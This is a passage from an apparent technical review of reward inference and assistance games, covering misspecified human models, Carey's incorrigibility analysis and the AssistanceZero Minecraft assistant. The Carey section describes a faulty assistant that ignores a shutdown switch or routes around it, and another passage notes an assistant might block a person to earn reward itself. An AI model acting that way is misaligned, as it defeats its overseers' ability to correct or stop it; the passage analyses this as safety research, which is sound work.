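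Hong and colleagues also derived upper limits on D for two biases, myopia and false beliefs about what actions do. The limits grow in proportion to the bias, but the constants are very large. On their grids, which have five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor allows a divergence of up to 500. The badly biased person in the opening example had a divergence of 0.19. Experiments are therefore a better guide than these formulas to the effects of realistically sized biases.

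### Grids, a lunar lander and ten people

On three 8×4 grids, the assistant had to infer only the reward for reaching a distant goal, which was actually 3. A nearer waypoint gave a reward of 1, some squares contained lava, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping and headed for the goal past the lava. Others were myopic and stopped at the waypoint. The assistant assumed they were all Boltzmann-rational. On every grid, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence, and no small divergence produced a large error.

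Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the unknown number was the horizontal position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines, and others hadn't finished learning to fly. Each estimate used 10,000 observations.

Ten people then flew a version with simplified controls. They didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the pad. The researchers trained a network to imitate them and used it in place of a real person. They then changed the assistant's human model in steps from a near-perfect pilot to this network, and the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model got closer to the network.

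This is encouraging but narrow evidence. The series ended with the same network that had stood in for the person, so the error was bound to become small by the end. The experiment adds that nothing went badly wrong on the way. In practice, researchers improving a human model don't know what the true model is, so they can't move straight towards it and may correct one bias while leaving another. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, so there were few ways for a wrong reward to look like the right one.

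### Why other theorems point the opposite way

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) sets a stricter standard, which requires an assistant with a wrong human model and unlimited data to find a reward with exactly the same best policies as the true one. An assistant that assumes people are perfectly rational meets this standard only if they are. An assistant that uses the Boltzmann model meets it for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. The person in the opening example fails this test, but someone who pointed to the right goal 55% of the time would pass, even though the model predicted 70%.

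If the assistant must recover the person's ranking of all policies, it can be wrong only about β. Even if it only needs to identify the best policies, it can't be wrong about the discount factor or how actions change the world.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) then asked how large the resulting errors can be. They used the STARC distance, which is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can leave the assistant with a reward about as far from the truth as an unrelated one.

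The proof relies on pairs of rewards that an assistant can't tell apart even with unlimited demonstrations. Suppose a person can travel to a destination directly or by way of a stop. Take any reward R, and define R′ by adding 98 for reaching the stop and subtracting 100 for leaving it. If the person's discount factor is 0.98, the changes cancel, since 98 − 0.98 × 100 = 0, and the person acts the same under R and R′. With a discount factor of 0.99, the changes add up to 98 − 99 = −1, so going by way of the stop is worth 1 less under R′ than under R. If the amounts added and subtracted were ten times as large, it would be worth 10 less. An assistant that plans with 0.99 may therefore need to know whether the person's reward is R or R′.

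A wrong belief about how actions work has a similar effect. On a slippery floor, someone who steps right might be equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any rightward move, and another gives 2 for a diagonal move and −1 for a straight one. A step right averages 1 under both rewards on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where a step right always goes straight, the first reward gives 1 and the second gives −1.

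These theorems are consistent with those of Hong and colleagues, who assume that only one reward fits the data best, which rules out pairs like R and R′. Their experiments also exclude such pairs, because with only one unknown number, no amounts can cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards may avoid some of their negative results. They also analyse the worst case, in which one bad pair of rewards makes a model unsafe, while Hong and colleagues' positive theorem concerns the average error for the true reward.

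The two groups also measure reward error differently. Suppose one person values A at 0.01 more than B, and another values B at 0.01 more than A. Their rewards are almost identical by Hong and colleagues' squared distance but complete opposites by the STARC distance. With β = 1, the first person chooses A 50.25% of the time and the second chooses it 49.75% of the time. A slight habit of choosing whatever is on the left could outweigh this difference and lead the assistant to infer the wrong preference.

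Confusing the two does little harm if the person really cares so little, but someone who cares a great deal and chooses very erratically would behave the same way. Skalse and Abate also show that requiring all rewards to have a certain size doesn't help, since a large reward may consist almost entirely of amounts that cancel out.

Hong and colleagues' results are therefore more relevant when a designer can describe the reward with a few parameters and has good reason to think those parameters are enough. If the reward is a neural network that can assign any value to any step, Skalse and Abate's results are more relevant.

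### Known and unknown irrationality

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied larger mismatches, including treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy. They used simulated people because researchers can't assign a bias to a volunteer or check the inferred reward against an independent record of what a real person wants. The biases included myopia, optimism, loss aversion and overestimating one's control over chance events.

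When the assistant knew the exact bias, irrational people were often easier to learn from than rational ones. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way whatever the reward, so the assistant learned almost nothing. A myopic driver who planned three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise. From this behavior, the assistant learned about as much as it would from narrowing the four possible rewards to two.

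Noise can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person always takes the better of two actions, whether it is slightly or much better. A Boltzmann-rational person makes fewer mistakes when the gap is larger, so the frequency of mistakes shows how strong the preference is.

But when the assistant assumed Boltzmann rationality and the person had some other bias, inference could be worse than ignoring the person and keeping the prior. Chan and colleagues scored each belief by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. The assistant in the opening example has a log loss of about 5.1 after 30 actions, compared with 0.69 for an assistant that had learned nothing.

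One of their grids shows how this happens with a myopic person. One reward is nearby, and another is beyond the distance the person plans ahead. The person walks to the nearby one. A Boltzmann assistant assumes that they considered both, and infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more. But the person's choice is no evidence about the distant reward, so an assistant that knew how far ahead they looked would leave its belief about that reward unchanged.

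An approximate model of the person was often enough. Assistants that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than those that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an assistant that mistook a short planning horizon for steep discounting of later rewards. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that a wrong discount factor can be disastrous for some rewards, but averaged over the 64 candidate rewards in Chan and colleagues' main simulations, modeling myopia roughly correctly was much safer than leaving it out.

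### Options the person never considered

A person may choose sensibly among the options they notice but overlook others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye, and never notices a cheaper bag with more peanuts on the same shelf. An assistant that assumes the shopper compared the two bags will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

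The error comes from which options the Boltzmann model counts in its denominator. If the shopper noticed only one bag, they would buy it regardless of what they wanted, so the purchase is no evidence of their preferences. But if the assistant assumes there were two options whose values differ by 1, with β = 2, each purchase multiplies the odds by 7.4, and four weekly trips would produce odds of almost 3,000 to 1.

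Freedman and colleagues tested this on four 20×20 grids with lava. A simulated person picked the best path from a limited set, and the assistant interpreted the choice as if it came from a different set. Regret measured how much reward the assistant lost compared with one that knew the real options. The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch they tested, because the assistant usually chose an equally good path anyway. The averages depended on what the person could choose:

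| The person's real options | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Include the best path | Between −0.04 and 0.04 |
| Lack the best path, but the assistant knows them all | 0.23 |
| Lack the best path, and the assistant doesn't know them all | 2.06 |

In the last case, regret reached 24.7. A person who can choose only between two bad routes through lava picks the slightly better one. If the assistant thinks that all the alternatives were shorter and safer, it concludes that the person likes lava and long journeys, when in fact the person dislikes both.

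Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options instead of too few. This makes the worst case less likely, but it can still do harm. The peanut example is a case of assuming too many options, and so is another of their experiments, in which the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The assistant assumed the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava without reaching the goal, and this one extra option caused a regret of 0.67.

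### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't reveal both a person's biases and their wants, so an assistant can't count on solving these problems by watching for longer. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The assistant sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

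For any reward, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. Suppose a person goes to the gym every Monday and skips it every Tuesday. They may be rational and want exactly that, they may want the opposite and always choose the worst action, or they may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. More observation won't help, since the proof already assumes the assistant knows exactly how the person behaves. This ambiguity is more dangerous than the one in the travel example, where the rewards disagreed only when the discount factor changed, because here the rewards can be opposites in the same world.

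A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Any explanation of the behaviour must be able to generate it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into an explanation in which the person wants nothing, or one in which they want exactly what they do. These explanations are therefore among the simplest possible.
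3. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines. A sensible explanation is therefore about as simple as one in which the person wants the opposite and always fails.
4. A sensible explanation also has to specify how large each bias is, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This information makes it longer than the explanations in step 2.

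The argument holds even if the shortest way to describe someone's behaviour is to describe their real wants and biases, because a short addition to that description can work out the behaviour from it and then discard the wants.

The fourth step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, supported by evidence that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that even one person's view changes over time. The lengths of the explanations also depend on the programming language, and a language designed for the purpose could make the sensible explanation the shortest. But the third step is a problem by itself, because it means we can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its opposite.

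People judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from behaviour alone, such as what counts as a reasonable goal or an obvious mistake. A designer can build some of these into an assistant, such as Boltzmann rationality, but the assistant can't confirm them by watching people.

### Repairing the human model

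In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data with as few such assumptions as possible. They describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline. An assistant that knew how people plan could tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late, but one that used a noisy-rational model couldn't.

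"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" replaced the hand-written human model with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and predicts the person's path. It assumed that the person plans in the same way on similar tasks, and tested two ways of separating the planner from the reward. The first method trained the network on tasks where the reward was known, then used it to infer rewards on new tasks. The second started the network close to rational planning and adjusted it together with the rewards. Without that starting point, the second method could have settled on the opposite of the true reward and a planner that minimizes reward.

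The simulated people were myopic, overconfident, too cautious or tempted by nearby rewards. Learning their biases sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was a less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and this cost far more than learning the biases gained. An exact planner with a slightly wrong human model did better. More accurate networks could change that result. They would not remove the need for tasks with known rewards or for the assumption that people are nearly rational. (A later study of a Minecraft assistant compared eight human models directly.)

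Inferring β together with θ is a more modest repair. In the opening example, the assistant would notice that the person's actions are less consistent than the model predicted and lower its estimate of the person's reliability from 70% to 60%. The odds for the wrong goal after 30 actions would then be (6/4)⁶, or about 11 to 1 instead of 160 to 1. That gives the person more time to object, but the odds still grow with more data. According to Skalse and Abate, β is also the only parameter that a Boltzmann assistant can get wrong and still rank policies correctly. Inferring β mainly corrects the assistant's confidence, but the bias in this example affects which goal it favours.

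The assistant could also allow for a person who is wrong more often than right. Then a 60%-reliable person with the wrong goal and a 40%-reliable person with the right goal predict the same actions, so observing the person doesn't change the assistant's relative belief in these two explanations. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed reward again. Staying uncertain is safer than false certainty, but the assistant no longer learns anything from the person.

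A more specific hypothesis about the bias can do better if it predicts different behaviour in different situations. A myopic person makes mistakes when the better goal is far away but not when it is close. An assistant that sees both situations can tell myopia from a preference for the nearer goal. This helps explain why Chan and colleagues' assistants did well when they assumed the right type of bias, and why Shah and colleagues needed several tasks.

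Adding hypotheses also has costs. Each combination of a reward and a bias needs its own Q-values. New rewards can also be hard to tell apart. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved a general version of the limit from the sunglasses example. Suppose the true goal has k best actions, all of which are also among the m best actions for another goal. If the assistant's prior for the true goal is b, one such action from a perfectly rational person raises its belief to only

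bm / (bm + (1 − b)k).

If the two goals have the same best actions, then k = m and the belief doesn't move.

### Helping without inferring a reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives up the attempt to find θ. The 2024 paper trains an assistant to increase the person's influence over what happens next, a quantity known as empowerment. The person and the assistant act together, and neural networks learn which future states tend to follow from their actions. The assistant's reward is

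r = (φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) − φ′(s, aᴿ)) · ψ(g),

where ψ(g) represents a future state g. The term with φ estimates how strongly the present points to g when the network knows the human's action aᴴ, and the term with φ′ does the same without it. The difference is large when the person's action has a large effect on what follows. Standard reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to bring about such situations.

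Since this method doesn't use Θ or assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, the assistant can't become confident in the wrong goal. In the cooking game, it would have a reason to add meat first, because the person could then still make either dish.

However, influence is only a stand-in for what people want, and the same one is used for everyone. For example, someone who asks an assistant to finish packing wants fewer decisions left to make. An empowering assistant has no belief about the destination, so it can't work out when to fetch the skis or whether a question justifies interrupting the person. Giving people more influence also increases the effect of their mistakes. An objective that counts only influence gives a driverless car no reason to treat the toddler from *The Off-Switch Game* differently from an adult.

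### When the true reward lies outside Θ

An assistant that keeps a belief over rewards can learn only about rewards in Θ. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an assistant that cannot represent consent, for example, will treat corrections about consent as noise or isolated exceptions. The paper also warns that agents able to modify themselves could drop such concepts because the concepts seem unnecessary for a narrow measure of performance. It presents this as a theoretical possibility and has not tested it in deployed systems.

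*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyzes how a missing reward affects an assistant's willingness to accept shutdown. In its game, the assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The hidden θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and recommends an action.

In one case out of ten, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus, and the assistant values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. It still has the right prior over θ and updates on what the person recommends. But it now values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so no recommendation can change its choice. When θ is 1, the result is −50. This happens 5% of the time and outweighs everything the pair can gain in the other cases. Even with the best possible instructions, they average

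0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Carey then adds an off switch that the person can press after the assistant has started the risky action. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty assistant ignores the switch because it expects a reward of 2 or 54 from carrying on. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the assistant waited for the person because it thought its action might do harm. Here the assistant may be unsure of θ but is certain that the action is good, so it can only interpret the press as one of the person's occasional mistakes. The earlier theorem doesn't apply because it requires a correct posterior.

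Programming the assistant to obey every shutdown order, whatever it believes, solves this version of the game. The person recommends the safe action and presses the switch if the assistant does anything else. A working assistant then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the switch doesn't work on some other route to the same outcome, the faulty assistant takes that route.

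Carey tried two ways to remove this incentive. The first was a large reward for shutting down, but this makes even a working assistant shut itself down, so the assistant is no use to anyone. The second gives the assistant as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected to get by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the assistant's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit, for instance because the assistant can use the switch's parts for something else.

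The sign error and its 10% frequency are made up, but the argument doesn't depend on them. The assistant will ignore the switch whenever every reward it considers possible favours continuing. A wide enough Θ would prevent this, but Carey points out that reasoning over every reward that might matter is intractable and any approximation would also have to be free of errors. Designers could rely on the off-switch theorem if they had made no such errors, but they install a shutdown button in case they have.

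## AssistanceZero: a learned belief over building goals in Minecraft

A wide Θ makes it less likely that the true reward is missing, but the planners that solved the cooking game stored a separate value for every element of Θ. That works for ten recipes. Laidlaw and colleagues count fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier assistance games, and in 2025 they built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, using a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. The person and the assistant build a house together without talking, and only the person sees the blueprint.

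### The building game

The game takes place on an 11×10×10 grid, where each of the 1,100 cells holds one of ten block types, including air. A house can fill at most 9×8×8 cells, and ten choices for each of just 400 cells would give 10⁴⁰⁰ combinations. At every step, each player can wait, move one cell, place a block or break one. The paper reports over 20,000 possible actions. Placing and breaking account for only about 12,100, so the total seems to include handing blocks to the other player, which serves no purpose in the version the researchers used because blocks were unlimited. Players have a short reach and can't break air, so few of these actions are possible at any moment.

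The reward parameters θ are the finished house. Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of placements and breaks that would turn the current state s into the house θ. Then

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

where s′ is the state after both players have acted. A correct placement or break earns 1 point, an incorrect one loses 1, and both players receive the total. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would punish correct actions.) An episode ends when the house is finished or after 1,500 steps.

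The assistant can help in some ways while knowing little about the goal. Almost any house needs a foundation, so the assistant can start digging once it sees the outline. It needs much more specific information to help with decorations.

The houses come from *CraftAssist*, a project that recorded people building 2,586 houses of their own design. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank houses that were somewhat too large for the grid and set some of the collection aside for testing. Each training episode uses a house drawn from the rest, so the prior covers at most 2,586 of the 10⁴⁰⁰ arrangements that the assistant can represent. Because the test houses are new, the assistant has to learn what houses tend to look like and work out the particulars from what the person does.

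### Why PPO learned to do almost nothing

The researchers first fixed a human model, a neural network that imitates recorded players, which turned the game into an assistance POMDP. The game is too large for exact planning, but general-purpose reinforcement learning often works when part of the state is hidden. They tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that plays many episodes and gradually makes actions more likely if more reward than expected followed them. PPO easily learned to build a house when the goal was visible, but it barely helped the player when the goal was hidden.

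The table gives averages over 1,000 episodes with test houses. The person is the simulated one, and the actions are placements and breaks.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, search off during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

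Laidlaw and colleagues attribute PPO's poor performance to noisy rewards. Suppose 60% of the blocks an assistant places are right. It gains 0.2 points per block on average, but each block scores either +1 or −1, so it takes about 100 placements to distinguish the average gain from zero. The person's own gains and losses count toward the same total, which adds more noise. Early in training, the assistant has learned nothing about houses and most of its blocks are wrong. The clearest pattern in its data is that building loses points, so PPO learns to build little or nothing. The assistant then has few chances to learn that building earns points once the person's goal is clearer.

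The best PPO variant had no memory, received extra credit for choosing the right type of block, and earned reward only for its own actions. Rewarding only its own actions reduces the noise but also changes the assistant's objective. The researchers warn that an assistant with this reward may gain by stopping the person from acting so that it can place the blocks itself.

When PPO's network was also trained to predict the goal as a side task, the best version built only 2.8% of the house. PPO still learned its actions by trial and error because it had no way to use the predictions for planning. The comparison isn't entirely even, because PPO trained for about 4.9 million steps and AssistanceZero for about 8.2 million.

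### Planning with four predictions

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the 2017 program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself. AlphaZero chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. The search requires the state each move leads to and the reward it brings. In the building game, the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a house the assistant can't see, so AssistanceZero predicts both.

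A single recurrent neural network, one with a memory, reads the history h of states and actions. It has four outputs, which researchers call heads:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take next.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The goal head gives, for each cell of the grid, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
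- The human-action head gives a probability for each action the person might take next.

Each simulation in the search then goes as follows:

1. Starting from the current history, choose the assistant action a with the highest Q(h, a) + c π(a | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here π is the policy head's probability, N(h, a) is how often the search has tried the action, N(h) is the total for all actions, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that look promising but that the search has rarely tried.
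2. Draw an action for the person from the human-action head.
3. Apply both actions by the rules of the game, and calculate the expected reward from the goal head's probabilities.
4. Repeat from the new history until the search reaches one it hasn't visited. Run the network there and use the value head to estimate the rest.
5. Update the Q-value of every assistant action along the path.

The search runs 100 simulations per step in training and 20 in tests, which is about the most a single older graphics card can run in real time. The more often the search has tried an action, the more likely the assistant is to take it.

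Suppose the goal head gives a cell a 0.8 probability of being stone. Placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At a probability of 0.4, the expected reward is −0.2, so waiting is better. The search can also favor waiting because it can lead to more reward later. After each simulated action by the person, the network updates its probabilities from the longer history, so a branch where the assistant first watches the person lay two more blocks can lead to safer placements. The packing assistant had the same reason to ask before fetching the skis.

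The search scores the two players' actions using different beliefs about the goal. The person knows the goal, so a person placing wood is evidence that wood is right, and the search must score that action using the belief updated on it. The assistant's action gives no new evidence about the goal, so the search can score it using the belief from before the update. On average this gives the same answer as using the updated belief for both, but it keeps the randomness of the simulated person's action out of the assistant's score.

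Training alternates between playing episodes with this search and adjusting the network to reduce a loss. For one step of an episode, the loss is

D(search ‖ π) + 0.01 (V − G)² − 3 log p(θ | h) + λ D(p(θ | h) ‖ p₀(θ)) − log p(aᴴ | h),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term pulls the policy head towards the actions that the search preferred. The second pulls the value head's estimate V towards G, the discounted reward that actually followed. The third and fifth train the goal head and the human-action head to give high probability to the true house and to the person's real next action.

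The fourth term keeps the goal head close to p₀, the prediction it made when the search first played that step. Its weight λ rises from 0 to 30 during training. Without this term, the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, likely because the stored experience covered so few. The researchers ran 256 games in parallel and trained on stored experience amounting to 1,024 steps from each, less than one full-length episode, so the store probably covered only a few hundred houses at a time. In a smaller test, removing the term lowered the assistant's share of the building from 25% to 18%, though each figure had a margin of about 5 points, and removing the network's memory lowered the share to zero.

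The full training run took 8.2 million steps, or about 5,500 full-length episodes, with 100 simulations at nearly every step. The researchers wrote their own simulator, which runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft. No group of volunteers could have played that much, so the method depends on a simulated person.

### A belief stored cell by cell

Unlike Bayesian IRL, AssistanceZero never calculates how likely the person's behaviour would be under each candidate reward. The researchers chose the house for each training episode, so they could afterwards train the goal head on the correct answer. A network that minimizes −log p(θ | h) over many such episodes moves towards the true posterior for those episodes, since no other set of probabilities has a lower average loss. Statisticians call this amortized inference. Most of the computation happens once, during training, and each new belief then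 takes a single pass through the network. POMCP, the sampling planner from the cooking game, represents its belief as a collection of possible goals, which would almost never include the right house out of 10⁴⁰⁰.

The goal head predicts each cell separately, so its output is cruder than a posterior over whole houses. Suppose a wall of 20 blocks is equally likely to be all wood or all stone. The goal head gives wood and stone a probability of one half each in every cell. If those probabilities were treated as independent, an all-wood wall would have a probability of about one in a million, and a mix of wood and stone would be almost certain.

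The simplification does little harm in this game because the reward adds up cell by cell, so the expected reward of placing a block depends only on that block's probability. The network's output at any single moment can't express that walls usually match, but a well-trained network has learned this from the training houses. Once the person places one piece of wood, it can raise the probability of wood in all the remaining cells at once. Helping a person who cared about combinations, and would accept either wood or stone as long as the wall matched, would require a different output.

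The other approximation concerns the human model. With an explicit Bayesian update, a designer who finds that people behave differently from the model can replace the likelihood and keep the rest. Here the network's weights encode both the simulated person's habits and the prior over houses, so the designer has to retrain the network to change those habits. The loss also doesn't measure accuracy for people and houses unlike those in training. Laidlaw and colleagues judged their assistants by blocks and actions. They did not test whether the goal head's probabilities were calibrated, a test that Bajgar and colleagues did run for QVIRL.

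### With the search switched off

The last row of the results table shows that the assistant does just as well with the search off, when it acts directly on the policy head's output. The instructions with the published code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, suggest this setting for computers without a graphics card. As Laidlaw and colleagues argue, the result rules out the possibility that AssistanceZero beats PPO merely by computing more during the test. It also means that the policy head has absorbed most of what the search found during training, which complicates the picture of an assistant that plans under uncertainty.

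In this mode, the assistant chooses actions without using the goal head's probabilities. It still responds to evidence because all four heads share the same internal features, and the policy head learned from a search that waited when the goal was unclear and built when it was clear. But the uncertainty is now implicit in the network's memory. A designer can look at the goal head to see which house the network predicts, though the policy head's next action may not fit that prediction. Making the goal head more cautious would change what the assistant does only with the search on, because the search uses the goal head to calculate expected rewards.

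This still differs from training a language model with a disagreement penalty. AssistanceZero learned its policy in episodes where the goal was hidden and the person gradually revealed it, so training rewarded adapting to the individual. It is hard to prove anything about that policy, because the off-switch theorem applies to an assistant that compares its options using a correct belief, and a network that has learned to imitate such comparisons may stop doing so in unfamiliar situations. The building game couldn't reveal this failure, since it has no off switch and the assistant can't ask questions.

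### Eight models of the person

All of this needs a simulated person who behaves enough like a real one. The researchers built eight and trained an assistant with each.

Two of them pursue the reward. One is a PPO player trained to build alone, with a bonus for randomness that makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational, and the other is an AlphaZero player. Three more imitate recorded play by five people, who built houses in 18 episodes, nine alone and nine with an experienced Minecraft player as the assistant. One learned from the solo episodes, one from the assisted episodes and one from both.

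The last three use piKL, a method Jacob and others published in 2022. It runs a tree search for actions that earn reward, but uses an imitator's predictions in place of the policy head, so the search mostly considers actions a person might take. A constant sets the balance between earning reward and imitating people.

The table shows each model's prediction error on the solo recordings, how much of a house it builds alone in ten minutes, and how well the resulting assistant did. Laidlaw and colleagues paired each assistant with all eight simulated people, and the last column gives the median number of actions the simulated person needed. Without an assistant, the median was 241.

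| Human model | Prediction error | House built in 10 minutes | Person's actions with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 227 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 212 |
| Imitation, solo play | 2.11 | 30% | 204 |
| Imitation, assisted play | 2.13 | 40% | 190 |
| Imitation, both | 1.89 | 41% | 201 |
| piKL, solo play | 2.18 | 66% | 181 |
| piKL, assisted play | 2.25 | 74% | 176 |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 75% | 182 |
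| Real people | – | 80% | – |

The prediction error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual action. An error of 1.98 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. PPO's error of 12.23 corresponds to about one in 200,000, which is worse than spreading the probability evenly over all 20,000 or so actions. A model trained to build efficiently gives nearly all its probability to one next move, and people keep making different ones. The field's standard human model was therefore the worst of the eight at predicting people, and it also produced the least helpful assistant. But the paper lists only one setting for the randomness bonus, so a noisier Boltzmann player might have predicted people better.

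The imitators predict single actions well but build too slowly. Each small mistake makes the situation slightly less like the recordings, which makes the next mistake more likely. After 20 minutes, the imitator trained on both kinds of play had finished 71% of a house, compared with 95% for real people. Adding search with piKL corrects this drift. piKL built faster than people when reward had more weight and more slowly when imitation did. The researchers chose a setting that matched people's pace but was slightly less accurate.

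The rest of the experiments used the piKL model trained on both kinds of play. The model trained only on assisted play gave a slightly better assistant by this measure (176 actions instead of 182), but each figure comes from only 100 episodes per pairing, and the chosen model predicted people better. The clearest result in the table is that the most accurate imitator led to a worse assistant, which left the simulated person with about 20 more actions than the piKL assistants did. Predictive accuracy alone would therefore have picked the wrong model, as Milli and Dragan's experiment had also suggested.

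Two features of the chosen model limit what it can represent. First, its search assumes the assistant will do nothing, so the simulated person never plans an action for the sake of what the assistant will learn from it. Any teaching has to come from the imitated part, which was trained on nine assisted episodes. Second, all the recorded behaviour comes from five people. The published code rightly tests each imitator on a participant left out of its training, but five people can't show how widely players differ.

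### The study with sixteen people

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 participants. Each received a different test house and built it five times. The first attempt was solo practice. In the other four, participants built alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an experienced human player. The order of these four varied, which matters because people get faster at a house they have already built. Participants saw the house as a transparent blueprint in the game, but they didn't know which assistant they were playing with. None of the three assistants could see the blueprint or had seen the houses before. Participants filled in a questionnaire after each round.

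Participants rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings, with 90% confidence intervals, were 1.7 ± 0.3 for the imitation-trained assistant, 3.1 ± 0.4 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 ± 0.5 for the human expert. These numbers fit the paper's main text, which describes a sizeable gap between AssistanceZero and the expert, better than they fit one caption, which describes AssistanceZero as nearly as helpful as the expert.

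Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). The paper plots this reduction but doesn't give its average size in the text. In simulation, the same assistant had cut the person's actions from 245 to 179, or 27%. Counting actions captures an assistant's mistakes, because the person has to break the wrong blocks, but it leaves out walking and the time and attention people spend monitoring the assistant.

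Participants were most impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one recording, it built a house's stone walls one block too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant broke the rest. As in training, breaking a block was evidence about the intended house, like any other action. Nobody had programmed a command for corrections. In other recordings, the assistant dug out a foundation after the person marked its outline, and finished a roof the person had begun.

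This is stronger evidence than the small pilot with the cooking game, but it is still one assistant, tested by 16 people who built one house each. The researchers compared the eight human models only in simulation, so the study doesn't show whether real people would also have preferred the piKL-trained assistant to one trained with an imitator. (How far simulated users can stand in for real ones is a wider problem.)

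### What the comparison leaves open

The imitation-trained assistant was meant to represent how developers build today's AI assistants. The researchers first trained a network on 10,000 episodes of a simulated person building, with the goal removed, to predict the next action much as a code-completion tool does. They then fine-tuned it on recordings of the human expert assisting, and searched 540 combinations of settings for the best result. With the piKL person, this assistant built 2.9% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%.

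Much of that gap may come from how much experience each assistant had. The fine-tuned assistant had nine episodes of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero practised for millions of steps with the true house as a training label and the true score as a reward. The result shows that practice against a good simulated person beats copying a few demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that assistance games beat current methods for training language models, because those methods follow imitation with reinforcement learning.

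Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out a full RLHF baseline. RLHF normally assumes a single agent, and raters usually compare single responses. In Minecraft a single response would be a single action, and more than half of an assistant's actions are movements. A rater could hardly say whether stepping left was more helpful than stepping up. But raters can also compare longer stretches of play, and Bayesian REX used rankings of whole recordings, so a baseline of that kind looks feasible, though laborious.

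The paper also doesn't test a simpler assistant that trains only the goal head, then walks to any cell where one block type is more than 50% likely and places that block there. If that assistant also built a quarter of the house, accurate prediction would explain most of the success, with little due to planning under uncertainty. PPO's failure when trained with an added goal-prediction task doesn't settle this, because PPO never acted on its predictions directly.

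Minecraft also makes the problem easier in several ways. Its rules are known exactly, so the only unknowns in the search are the person's behaviour and goal. The reward counts blocks, so a grid can fully describe what the person wants, and nearly every action gets an immediate score. The test houses come from the same collection as the training houses, so the prior suits them well. A player who wanted a bridge, or who changed the plan halfway through, would fall outside the assistant's training. The researchers also assigned the houses instead of letting participants choose, which made it possible to check the result but left out the case where people are unsure what they want.

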